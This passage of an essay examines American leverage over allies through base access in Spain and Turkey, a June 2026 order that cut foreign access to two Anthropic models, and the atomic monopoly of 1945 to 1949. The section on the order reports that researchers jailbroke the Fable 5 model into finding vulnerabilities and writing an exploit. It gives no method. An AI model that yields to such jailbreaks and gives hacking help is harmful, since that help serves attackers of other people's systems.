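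Britain let American aircraft use RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean for limited defensive purposes, but declined to authorise wider offensive use of its bases in Cyprus. Such a limit is hard to enforce, because an attack on a missile launcher can count as defending a city within its range. Trump still complained that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, was no Winston Churchill. But Britain's partial consent and Germany's willingness to take the aircraft made Spain's refusal easier to absorb, because Washington needed only enough allies in the right places to agree.

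Spain's refusal therefore achieved less than Turkey's, which removed a whole front from the plan. Spain only made the Americans move some tankers and find other routes. This probably added little to the cost of the war, and Iran added far more. Spain did achieve its ministers' stated aim of keeping its territory out of a campaign that its government considered illegal.

Trump renewed the threat on 8 July at the NATO summit in Ankara, where he said he had ordered his Treasury secretary to end all trade with Spain, "including visits". His main reason this time was Spain's refusal to spend 5% of its national income on defence. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's office called it business as usual, and Sánchez described a cordial talk with Trump about football and golf. Trade had continued normally after the March threat, according to Chronicle.lu's *Trump Orders Halt to US Trade With Spain Over NATO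 Spending, Iran* (2026). An American official now promised a list of Spanish products that Trump might embargo within days. By mid-October there was still no general embargo.

Meanwhile the American armed forces were spending more in Spain. In late August the Air Force gave notice of a contract to enlarge the aircraft parking area at Morón, as the defence news site TWZ first reported in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026). Safety distances currently prevent armed B-52 bombers from parking there. The new area would hold three of them, or nine unarmed aircraft, and have ten new refuelling points. OKdiario's *EEUU se prepara para hacer un cambio sin precedentes en la base* gives the Air Force's budget request as $75.5 million, and 环球网's *美军拟改造西班牙空军基地，将容纳更多B-52轰炸机* (2026) gives the total for the construction programme in Spain as nearly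 $500 million. Rota received its sixth American destroyer in October.

In March Trump had said that Spain had "absolutely nothing that we need". The construction is good evidence against him, and it shows that the refusal did not make the armed forces want the bases less. None of it was a response to the refusal, though, because the two governments had agreed on the destroyers in 2023 and military budgets take years to prepare. Neither government gave notice to end the bases agreement before the deadline of 21 November, so it will run for another year, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El vencimiento del plazo de preaviso consolida la prórroga del convenio*.

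Washington may also gain use of the bases by waiting for a change of government. Sánchez's party lost the general election of 29 November. Enikos' *Ισπανία*, which relays an analysis from The Conversation, predicts that the conservative leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, will repair relations with Washington, and lists the use of the bases among the first things that could change. Feijóo's party had supported the war. Turkey's refusal depended on three votes and Spain's on the survival of a minority government. A hegemon that expects a friendlier government has less reason to coerce the present one.

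### What protected Spain from retaliation

The EU sets trade policy for all its members, so Spain cannot make its own trade deals. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, was sitting beside Trump when Trump made the March threat, and told reporters afterwards that the EU negotiated tariffs "only together or not at all", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Spain with trade embargo over base dispute* (2026). This made punishing Spain riskier, because Washington would have to expect a response from the whole bloc.

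But EU rules don't bind American officials, who can still single out one member's goods. In 2018 the first Trump administration put heavy duties on Spanish black olives, and Spain's share of the American market fell from 49% in 2017 to 19% in 2024. The tariff threat over Greenland also named individual countries. So the common policy protects Spain only as far as its partners are willing to retaliate on its behalf, and it is unclear how strongly they would have retaliated over Spanish olive oil.

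After the Supreme Court's February ruling, Trump could no longer use the 1977 emergency-powers law for tariffs, but trade lawyers think he could still use it to ban Spanish imports, according to The Standard's *How can Trump cut off all trade with Spain*. He would first have to declare that Spain posed an "unusual or extraordinary threat" to the United States. Peter Shane, a law professor at New York University, found it hard to see how a missed spending target would qualify. Jennifer Hillman of Georgetown University said the court had not decided whether the law permits a full embargo, as mfor.hu's *Donald Trump az amerikai–spanyol kereskedelem leállításával fenyeget* reported. For tariffs he would need other laws, which require official findings that particular imports threaten national security or that a country trades unfairly. Trump ordered such investigations in March, but by July the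 government had published no findings. The law slowed tariffs but arguably left an import ban available, so something else must explain why he did not impose one.

He had reason to be cautious, because a complete break in trade would have cost American exporters more sales than Spanish ones. The United States sold Spain $26.6 billion of goods in 2025 and bought $21.35 billion. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney also use jet-engine parts imported from Spain. Spain is less exposed to American pressure than many European countries, and its government said it could help the industries an embargo would hit.

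In October the US Federal Maritime Commission proposed narrower measures aimed at Spain alone. It would charge $200,000 each time a Spanish-flagged ship enters an American port from abroad, and limit imports such as olive oil, cosmetics and ceramics. The dispute is separate from the one over Iran and began in November 2024, when Spain turned away American-flagged ships linked to Israel. The fee would affect few ships, since Spain's merchant fleet has fewer than a hundred, but the goods at risk make up 17% of Spain's exports to the United States, according to El Español's *Trump amenaza 2.800M en exportaciones de España a EEUU* (2026). The measures are not yet in force, and the commission is taking comments until 14 December.

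The same dispute shows how replaceable Spanish ports are. Before the refusals, the American-flagged ships of one Maersk subsidiary called in Spain about seven times a month. They made only six Spanish calls in 2026, while calls at Tangier in Morocco rose to about four a month, according to PortNews' *US regulator proposes $200,000 fee on Spanish ships* (2026). The company could mostly substitute Tangier, a short distance across the Strait of Gibraltar, for Spanish ports, but the commission still considered the loss serious enough to punish.

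### What bases supply and whether AI could replace it

Barry Posen's *Command of the Commons* (2003) counted a worldwide network of bases among the foundations of American control of the sea, the air and space. Bases supply at least five things, and AI would affect each differently. Claims about what a decisive AI lead would make possible are conjecture, unlike claims about present forces, which rest on evidence.

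The most obvious benefit of an allied base is range, together with the ability to stay near a target. In June 2025 seven American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back in about 37 hours, so the United States can already attack almost anywhere from home, but not often. If a bomber needs 24 hours on the ground between missions, it can fly 2.8 missions a week with a 37-hour round trip, and 4.7 with a 12-hour trip from a forward base. Uncrewed aircraft have no crew to tire, but they still burn fuel and wear out. If automated maintenance halved the time on the ground, the figures would rise to 3.4 and 7, so the forward base would add more missions than before.

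Today's uncrewed aircraft still depend on foreign bases. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters, and it lists their combat radius as just over 700 nautical miles, about a quarter of the distance from southern Spain to Tehran. When Niger's military rulers expelled American forces in 2024, the United States lost a drone base at Agadez that had cost about $110 million, along with much of its surveillance of the region. A larger fleet could end this dependence. If automated factories let a hegemon double its long-range fleet cheaply, it would be able to fly as many missions from home as it now flies from abroad, and one-way weapons need no fuel for a return trip. Nobody has shown that AI can make such fleets cheap enough.

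Warships raise the same issue. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, and Bradley Bowman, both of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research group, argued against removing the destroyers from Rota. According to Newsinfo's *Союзники США могли бы лишиться части прикрытия*, they argued that ships based there spend far more time on patrol than ships that must first cross the Atlantic. Crewless ships might change this more than crewless aircraft would. The American defence research agency DARPA has built *Defiant*, a vessel designed to spend up to a year at sea without people on board. Such a ship needs no food, beds or shore leave, but it still needs fuel, repairs and ammunition.

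Refuelling is harder to move to sea. The B-2s that attacked Iran refuelled several times from tankers that need long runways. Tankers were also among the aircraft the Americans had to move out of Spain. The US Navy is developing an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25, that takes off from aircraft carriers and should deliver about 15,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. A land-based KC-135 can carry up to 200,000 pounds. AI could fly both without crews, but it would not let a small aircraft carry as much as a large one, so replacing land-based tankers would take many carrier-based ones or aircraft that need much less fuel.

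AI offers least help with supply, as long as wars involve heavy armies. Lostumbo and colleagues (2013), in the RAND Corporation study *Overseas Basing of U.S. Military Forces*, found that light ground troops can fly from the United States almost as quickly as from bases in the region. Heavy units are harder to move by air. In April 2003 the US Air Force flew a small number of tanks from Germany to northern Iraq, but the equipment of a whole armoured division had to go by sea. Driverless trucks and ships would make it cheaper to move tanks to a port, but an ally would still have to open the port. The hegemon would stop needing the ally's port only if it could win without heavy armies, for instance by dropping large numbers of small machines from the air.

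Intelligence looks easiest to replace. Ramstein houses a relay station for American drones because the curve of the Earth blocks a direct signal from the United States. Satellites that pass data to one another by laser can carry the signal without a station in Germany, and drones that can fly themselves depend on it less. Radars on allied soil would matter less too if satellites could track missiles well enough. Allies also share what their agents and police learn. A hegemon without allies would have to gather this itself, perhaps through AI-assisted hacking, though how well it would do so is a guess.

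Finally, an ally supplies legal cover. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third state. A government that opens its bases therefore accepts some responsibility for the war, and its consent is evidence that the war has support abroad. AI cannot supply that consent. At most, it could let the hegemon fight without asking for it, by launching every attack from its own territory, the open sea or space.

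### What a decisive lead in AI would have changed

With decisive AI superiority, the United States would not have needed to send an armoured division through Turkey, and the vote of 1 March would have had no effect on the war. Washington could also have ignored Ankara's objections to the Armenian resolution four years later, because it would not have depended on Turkish runways. The lead would have made much less difference to the war on Iran, since other allies had already filled most of the gap left by Spain's refusal. This gives the existing-order reply some support, because the hegemon of 2026 could already do without any single European host.

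However, Washington still needed some allied bases. The aircraft that left Spain needed Ramstein, the bombers needed Fairford or Diego Garcia, and if Germany and Britain had refused too, the campaign would have been much slower and more expensive. Governments seldom refuse together, but the possibility gives Washington a reason to keep many allies content, including those whose bases it needs only as backups. A lead in AI large enough to replace the whole network would remove that reason all at once.

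Decisive AI superiority would also make Trump's remark about flying in and using the bases more serious. In 2026 seizing Rota would have meant fighting a NATO ally and alarming every other country that hosted American bases. If the United States no longer needed those countries, it would have little to lose by alarming them, though it would also have less use for Rota. Spain might then find it easier to refuse the use of its bases, but it might also have more trouble keeping the protection that came with them, since the destroyers at Rota help defend southern Europe against missiles.

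## The American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign access to two AI models

The United States needs its allies for bases, but they depend on it for AI because most of the world's best models run on servers under American control. Users abroad send questions over the internet and receive answers but never hold a copy of the model, so the company can cut them off within hours. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to do so for two of its models, barring allies on the same terms as adversaries.

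### The order

Anthropic introduced its first "Mythos" model in April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems. On 2 June the company announced it would extend this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It also offered the EU access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

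On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which was the same model with filters that redirected most requests about hacking to a weaker model.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Until further notice, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

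For years the United States had restricted exports of chips and the machines that make them. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, describes the June order as the first export control aimed at particular AI models. Its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely does not count as exporting it. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule meant to keep American goods from military intelligence services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second rule covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.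 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls, later told a House committee that his department had not consulted other agencies through a formal review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

### The government's reasons and the company's objections

The government published no detailed justification, so its reasons come mostly from officials who spoke to reporters. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that exploited one. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials claimed that the method gave users access to the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic had given the public, including foreign intelligence services, a tool it had called too dangerous to distribute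 widely. Ten days before the order, President Trump had asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for testing before release. According to Fox Business, the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of this arrangement. A senior official said the company then dismissed the government's concerns and lost its trust.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the facts, describing the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. People close to the company also denied that it had ignored any warning, saying that when officials first called, they demanded that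 it withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details.

The company also objected on principle. It believes no developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison tests itself. The Kimi result is easier to trust than the rest, because anyone with the hardware can download that model and check. But the government had an argument that did not depend on the Amazon report. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, and a cautious government could reasonably refuse to wait for that. That risk is a reason to keep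 Fable 5 from the general public, Americans included, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. It does not explain why the order also cut off vetted organisations in allied countries from Mythos 5.

### How the order ended

The EU lost the access Anthropic had offered it days earlier. British hospitals, banks and government researchers lost Fable 5 without warning after building it into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Prime Minister Starmer's government spent a weekend asking the White House for an exemption, and a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

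The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large democracies, met that week at Evian in France. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron led talks there on giving "trusted partners" access to the best models. DW reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, which is not a G7 member, asked for broad and inclusive access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that the meeting between leaders and AI companies did not take up the order and reached no conclusion.

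Americans complained as well. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the order. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for his evidence and his conditions for restoring access. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

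On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of American organisations, including their foreign employees. The same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 government-approved companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the government had requested the limit, and objected to making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from users, including partners abroad. Lutnick lifted all the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July.

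According to the public record, most of the credit goes to a bargain between the Commerce Department and Anthropic. Lutnick wrote in both letters that the company had worked with the government to address the risks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, since it had just filed to go public and its best product was offline.

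Commercial pressure on the government itself is harder to establish. Congress and industry complained before the first concession, but officials had already told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their concerns. The evidence for allied pressure is even weaker. Britain got nothing it asked for, and the first relief excluded every foreign organisation. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any rollback to apply to all countries, not just Britain, and it did.

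Allies happened to benefit from Anthropic's inability to separate foreigners from Americans, because American customers lost Fable 5 too and had the same interest in getting it back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, predicted after the order that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. If AI companies build such checks, Washington could cut off foreigners without affecting American users, and allies would lose the most useful group complaining alongside them.

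### The price of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of situation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that people whom an organisation serves badly can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and that loyalty makes them slower to leave. Complaints are usually more effective when the person complaining could go elsewhere. But exit can also weaken voice, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railway gave poor service for years. Its most demanding customers moved their goods to lorries, so the managers no longer heard from the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the losses.

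In June 2026 Britain could protest but could not credibly threaten to leave. Anthropic's American customers could not easily leave either, but they could go to court and had members of Congress who wanted their votes. Foreign governments depended on whatever attention the president chose to give them.

Hirschman's earlier book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), applies more directly to states. He argued that a country gains power over a trading partner because it can stop the trade, and that this power is greater when the partner would lose more and take longer to find a replacement. In the late 1930s Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only a small part of Germany's imports. Either government could have stopped the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered much.

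A state that leaves its present supplier therefore loses the difference in value between that supplier and the next best one, plus the cost of switching. This total loss measures how dependent the weaker state is, and dependence is one of the elements of domination in Lovett's definition. It also limits what the stronger state can demand. A government that would lose £1 billion a year by switching will put up with demands that cost it £900 million a year, but not £2 billion.

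In June Washington imposed a loss on its allies without demanding anything from them or offering terms on which they could avoid it. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument covers attempts to force a change of policy, so it probably would not have applied. The allies learned how much they might lose by leaving if Washington ever did make a demand.

### What allies could use instead

Older American models were the easiest substitute. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available everywhere, and in early July the EU was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, while it waited for Mythos. Most users could keep working, but they had moved from one American company to another, and the same government could restrict both, as the case of GPT-5.6 showed within two weeks.

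Open-weight models offer more independence, because a user who has downloaded one can keep it whatever happens between governments. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. RUSI notes that Qwen, made by Alibaba, is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Kimi K2.7 remained free to download the whole time the American order was in force.

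Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months. RUSI treats such figures with caution and adds that the gap depends on the task. Open models have nearly caught up on some hacking benchmarks, but closed models still lead in the hardest work, which is working out how to exploit a known weakness.

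So the loss in June was modest for most purposes and larger for a few. The signatories of the open letter called Anthropic's models an incremental advance over rivals such as Kimi, but wanted access restored because defenders needed the models. Both claims can be true if a small advantage matters a great deal in cybersecurity, where the defender has to find a flaw before the attacker does. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber defences.

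Relying on Chinese models has its own risks. A government may worry about flaws in a model's parameters that are hard to detect. Chinese companies are also not obliged to publish their next model, so an ally that relied on them could keep the current version but would depend on Beijing for later ones. It would also probably run the model on American-designed chips. European developers such as the French company Mistral raise fewer of these worries, but their general-purpose models have usually ranked below the leading American and Chinese ones.

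### The frontier premium

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defines the "frontier premium" as the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. This gap is the first part of what a state loses by leaving. The paper combines it with the speed of progress at the frontier to describe four possible worlds for middle powers.

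In "Chokepoint World" progress is fast and the premium large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, partly because it blocks distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has both the incentive and the means to ration its best models. The Carnegie paper presents the June order as an early sign of such a regime. "Tiered Access" has a large premium but slower progress, so allies that lose access fall behind more slowly. In "Transform or Die" progress is fast but good alternatives are cheap, so a country's success depends on how quickly it can reorganise its economy around them. "Adopt for Advantage" is the mildest case, with slow progress and a small premium, and countries gain by putting ordinary AI to good use.

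The two variables are more closely linked than a grid of four boxes suggests, because faster progress makes the same delay more costly. Suppose that some measure of what the best models can do, such as the length of the tasks they complete, doubles every *d* months, and that the alternatives lag by *L* months. The alternatives then have a share of the frontier's capability equal to 2^(−L/d). This share falls quickly as progress speeds up:

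| Doubling time at the frontier | 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2 months | 25% | 6% | 2% |

Let *c* be the smallest share of the frontier's capability that a country can manage with, and *d* the time capability takes to double. Exit stops being a real option when the lag exceeds *d* × log₂(1/*c*). A country that can manage with a quarter of the frontier's capability can be two doublings behind, which is eight months if capability doubles every four months and four months if it doubles every two. On this illustration, AISI's range of four to eight months is bearable at the slower pace, but at the faster pace even the lower end is at the limit. Real capability does not grow so smoothly, and a model that scores half as high on a test may be worth much more or much less than half as much.

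The quantity *c* is harder to estimate and depends on what the country needs the model for. A tax office can summarise documents with last year's model, so its *c* is low. A bank defending its network needs tools about as good as its attackers' tools. If the attackers are criminals using Kimi, the bank can use Kimi too, and access to the newest American models hardly matters. If the attacker is a government with the newest model, *c* is close to one and even a short lag is dangerous. An ally can therefore bear the loss of American AI as long as it does not need AI to resist the United States.

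Countries would therefore lose the option of exit at different times for different uses, first where they compete directly and last in routine office work. With decisive AI superiority, the leader's newest systems would be so far ahead that published models could not replace them in any contest with the leader. The leader might also be able to stop others from building better models. Copies already downloaded would keep working, so a country might still run its hospitals and tax offices without the leader's permission. But it would have no other supplier for the systems that decided economic or military competition, and the leader could demand almost anything in return for access to them.

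### Leverage in the supply chain

Winter-Levy and his co-authors conclude that, in almost every scenario, a country does best to control something the AI industry cannot do without. American AI depends on several such things from abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for AI.

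If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, however, the effect would be slow. Chip factories could keep using their existing machines until those needed ASML's engineers or spare parts, and American data centres could run for years on the chips they had bought. An embargo announced on 13 June would not have affected American AI by 1 July, and it would have hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea first. China's controls on rare earths in 2025 had quicker effects because many manufacturers held only small stocks.

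The United States also has leverage over the same companies. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and the United States claims legal authority over some foreign products that contain American technology. It has already pressed the Dutch government to keep the best machines from China. Taiwan is even less able to threaten the United States, since it relies on American weapons, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona that will gradually make the United States less dependent on the island.

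Still, replacing ASML would be very difficult. Its extreme ultraviolet machines took decades to develop, and a country trying to copy them would have to reproduce the skills of hundreds of suppliers. Dutch leverage is weak in a dispute of a few weeks, but it could be strong if Washington shut allies out for years and still needed ever more chips to stay ahead, as in Chokepoint World, where large amounts of computing power drive progress. But if AI systems helped American engineers design other ways of making chips, the Dutch could lose their leverage when they most needed it. They would also lose it if the American lead became decisive before the existing chips wore out.

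### What allies did afterwards

No allied government publicly threatened to withhold chips or machines in June. While the restrictions were still in place, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan regular talks on AI models, chips and cybersecurity, and a spokesman said its laws were not up for negotiation. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had concluded they should work with American suppliers where possible and build around them otherwise.

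Building alternatives to American models is expensive. Before the G7 summit, Mark Carney, who had urged countries at Davos to diversify, said that nobody had done wrong in the episode but that countries would do wrong if they ignored its lesson (Fortune, 2026). Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. In June a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what they called Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. The European Commission had just proposed a package to expand European computing capacity and open-source AI. The order strengthened the case for these plans, though the British fund and the Commission's proposals predated it. None could have produced a substitute for Mythos 5 by the end of the summer.

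Allies were just as dependent in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that Anthropic released an updated model without giving AISI its usual chance to test it first. The EU's cybersecurity agency had no access to the model either. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, took this as a sign that Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

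Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that mid-sized countries seek access guarantees from the American government rather than rely on commercial contracts, and keep paying for basic security, which still stops many attacks. A treaty would make a sudden cutoff more embarrassing and give the weaker party grounds for complaint. But Washington could break it with few consequences unless the other side could withhold something in return, so the countries that most need such a guarantee would have the least to offer for it.

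## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Britain had lost access to an American technology once before. British scientists helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, but in August 1946 Congress barred the US government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. The United States was the only state with the bomb from August 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan (historian Michael Gordin, Carnegie Council talk, 2010).

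During those four years no state could have answered an American atomic attack in kind, yet the United States did not take over the world or even force the Soviet Union out of Poland. Defenders of AI supremacy can cite this as a case in which a state with an unmatched weapon left most others alone, but that restraint is evidence of good character only if the United States had the power to dominate them.

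### What the bombers could have done

According to figures the Department of Energy released in 1993, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 at the end of 1948 and 170 at the end of 1949. Other tables give higher figures, such as the 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 that Scott Gartner lists for the same years in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Even the lower figures overstate what was ready for use. In early 1947 the government had parts for about seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. The number was so secret that many war planners had to guess it, and *The Quirks of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that they overestimated both the size of the arsenal and its readiness.

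In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reproduces the request and its map of the Soviet Union. By DOE's count, the stockpile passed 123 bombs in 1949 and 466 only in 1952.

Delivering the bombs was also difficult. The B-29 that destroyed Hiroshima flew about 1,500 miles each way from the island of Tinian. Moscow is about that far from London but more than 4,000 miles from Maine. Until longer-range bombers were ready in numbers, an attack on the main Soviet cities needed airfields in Britain or somewhere equally close. The bomb was also so large that the air force had to modify B-29s to carry it, and few had been modified.

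The Soviet army stood in the middle of Germany. Western intelligence credited it with 175 divisions, and although many of them were badly under strength, the Western armies had shrunk even more. The historian David Holloway describes an American war plan of the period which assumed that atomic bombing would not stop a Soviet advance. Under the plan, the United States and its allies would lose western Europe, try to hold Britain and North Africa, and later fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not bring down the government or keep the army out of western Europe.

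The monopoly fell well short of decisive superiority because the Soviet Union could occupy the countries that the United States most wanted to protect, even though it could not hit American cities.

### What the monopoly obtained

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more agreeable. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his hip pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Gregg Herken's *The winning weapon* (1988) uses official documents to explain why American diplomats never won Soviet concessions with the monopoly.

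The most ambitious attempt was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control all potentially dangerous atomic work, inspect every country, and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs first and that inspection come later. Under the American version, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had the bombs and the knowledge to build more. In the meantime, its security would have depended on an American promise. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention ended the plan's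 prospects, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The bomb did not loosen Soviet control of eastern Europe either, and in February 1948 communists took full power in Czechoslovakia. Truman later claimed that he had driven Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside its occupation zone. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for eleven months. In July the Americans sent B-29s to England. These aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and the only squadron that could was still in New Mexico, but most people took the move as an atomic threat. A 2013 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk calls the threat a failure because the blockade continued for ten months after the bombers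 arrived, but notes that the historian John Lewis Gaddis considers it a success. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, find that atomic weapons played no obvious part. Fear of the bomb did not stop Stalin from starting the crisis, and Truman never made an explicit threat.

Still, Soviet forces never shot down the supply planes, and one plausible reason is fear of a war that might turn atomic. The monopoly may have made Stalin more careful about how he challenged the West, but it did not make him obey it.

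Later nuclear powers also found it hard to extract concessions. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017, chapter "Standoffs"), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann analyse 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and those without them 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, against 33% in all other cases. After they adjusted for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, nuclear challengers still did no better, and the difference was not statistically significant.

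They explain this partly by the weapon's limits. A bomb can destroy a city, but challengers usually want to do things it cannot, such as take over a city, free hostages or change a government's policy. Using it would also bring sanctions, isolation and new alliances against the user. A challenger would accept those consequences only to save itself, and its survival is rarely at stake.

Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* uses the same data but concludes that the nuclear balance matters a great deal. It also reports that since 1945 challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 16 of 69 attempts, or 23%, so most of the apparent handicap of nuclear states comes from including the years before the bomb existed. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) argues that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help a challenger,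 though it finds that nuclear compellence succeeds only 30% of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann's own study found that 10 of 19 explicit nuclear threats succeeded, according to a review posted by the Center for Security Policy Studies (2017), which is a better rate but based on very few cases. Even on these more favourable estimates, a nuclear state often fails to get what it demands.

None of these figures directly measures the American monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann list every threat in their data made by a nuclear-armed state, and the earliest American one dates from 1961. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States never made the kind of open demand, backed by force, that they count, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered one.

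### Calls for an ultimatum or a war

Some people wanted the West to use the American atomic monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leader of the campaign against nuclear weapons. He reasoned that once both sides had atomic bombs, a war between them would ruin everyone, and that only a world government with a monopoly of force could reliably prevent it. He therefore thought the West should press for such a government while it alone had the bomb. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if it refused. He thought the Soviet government would probably give way.

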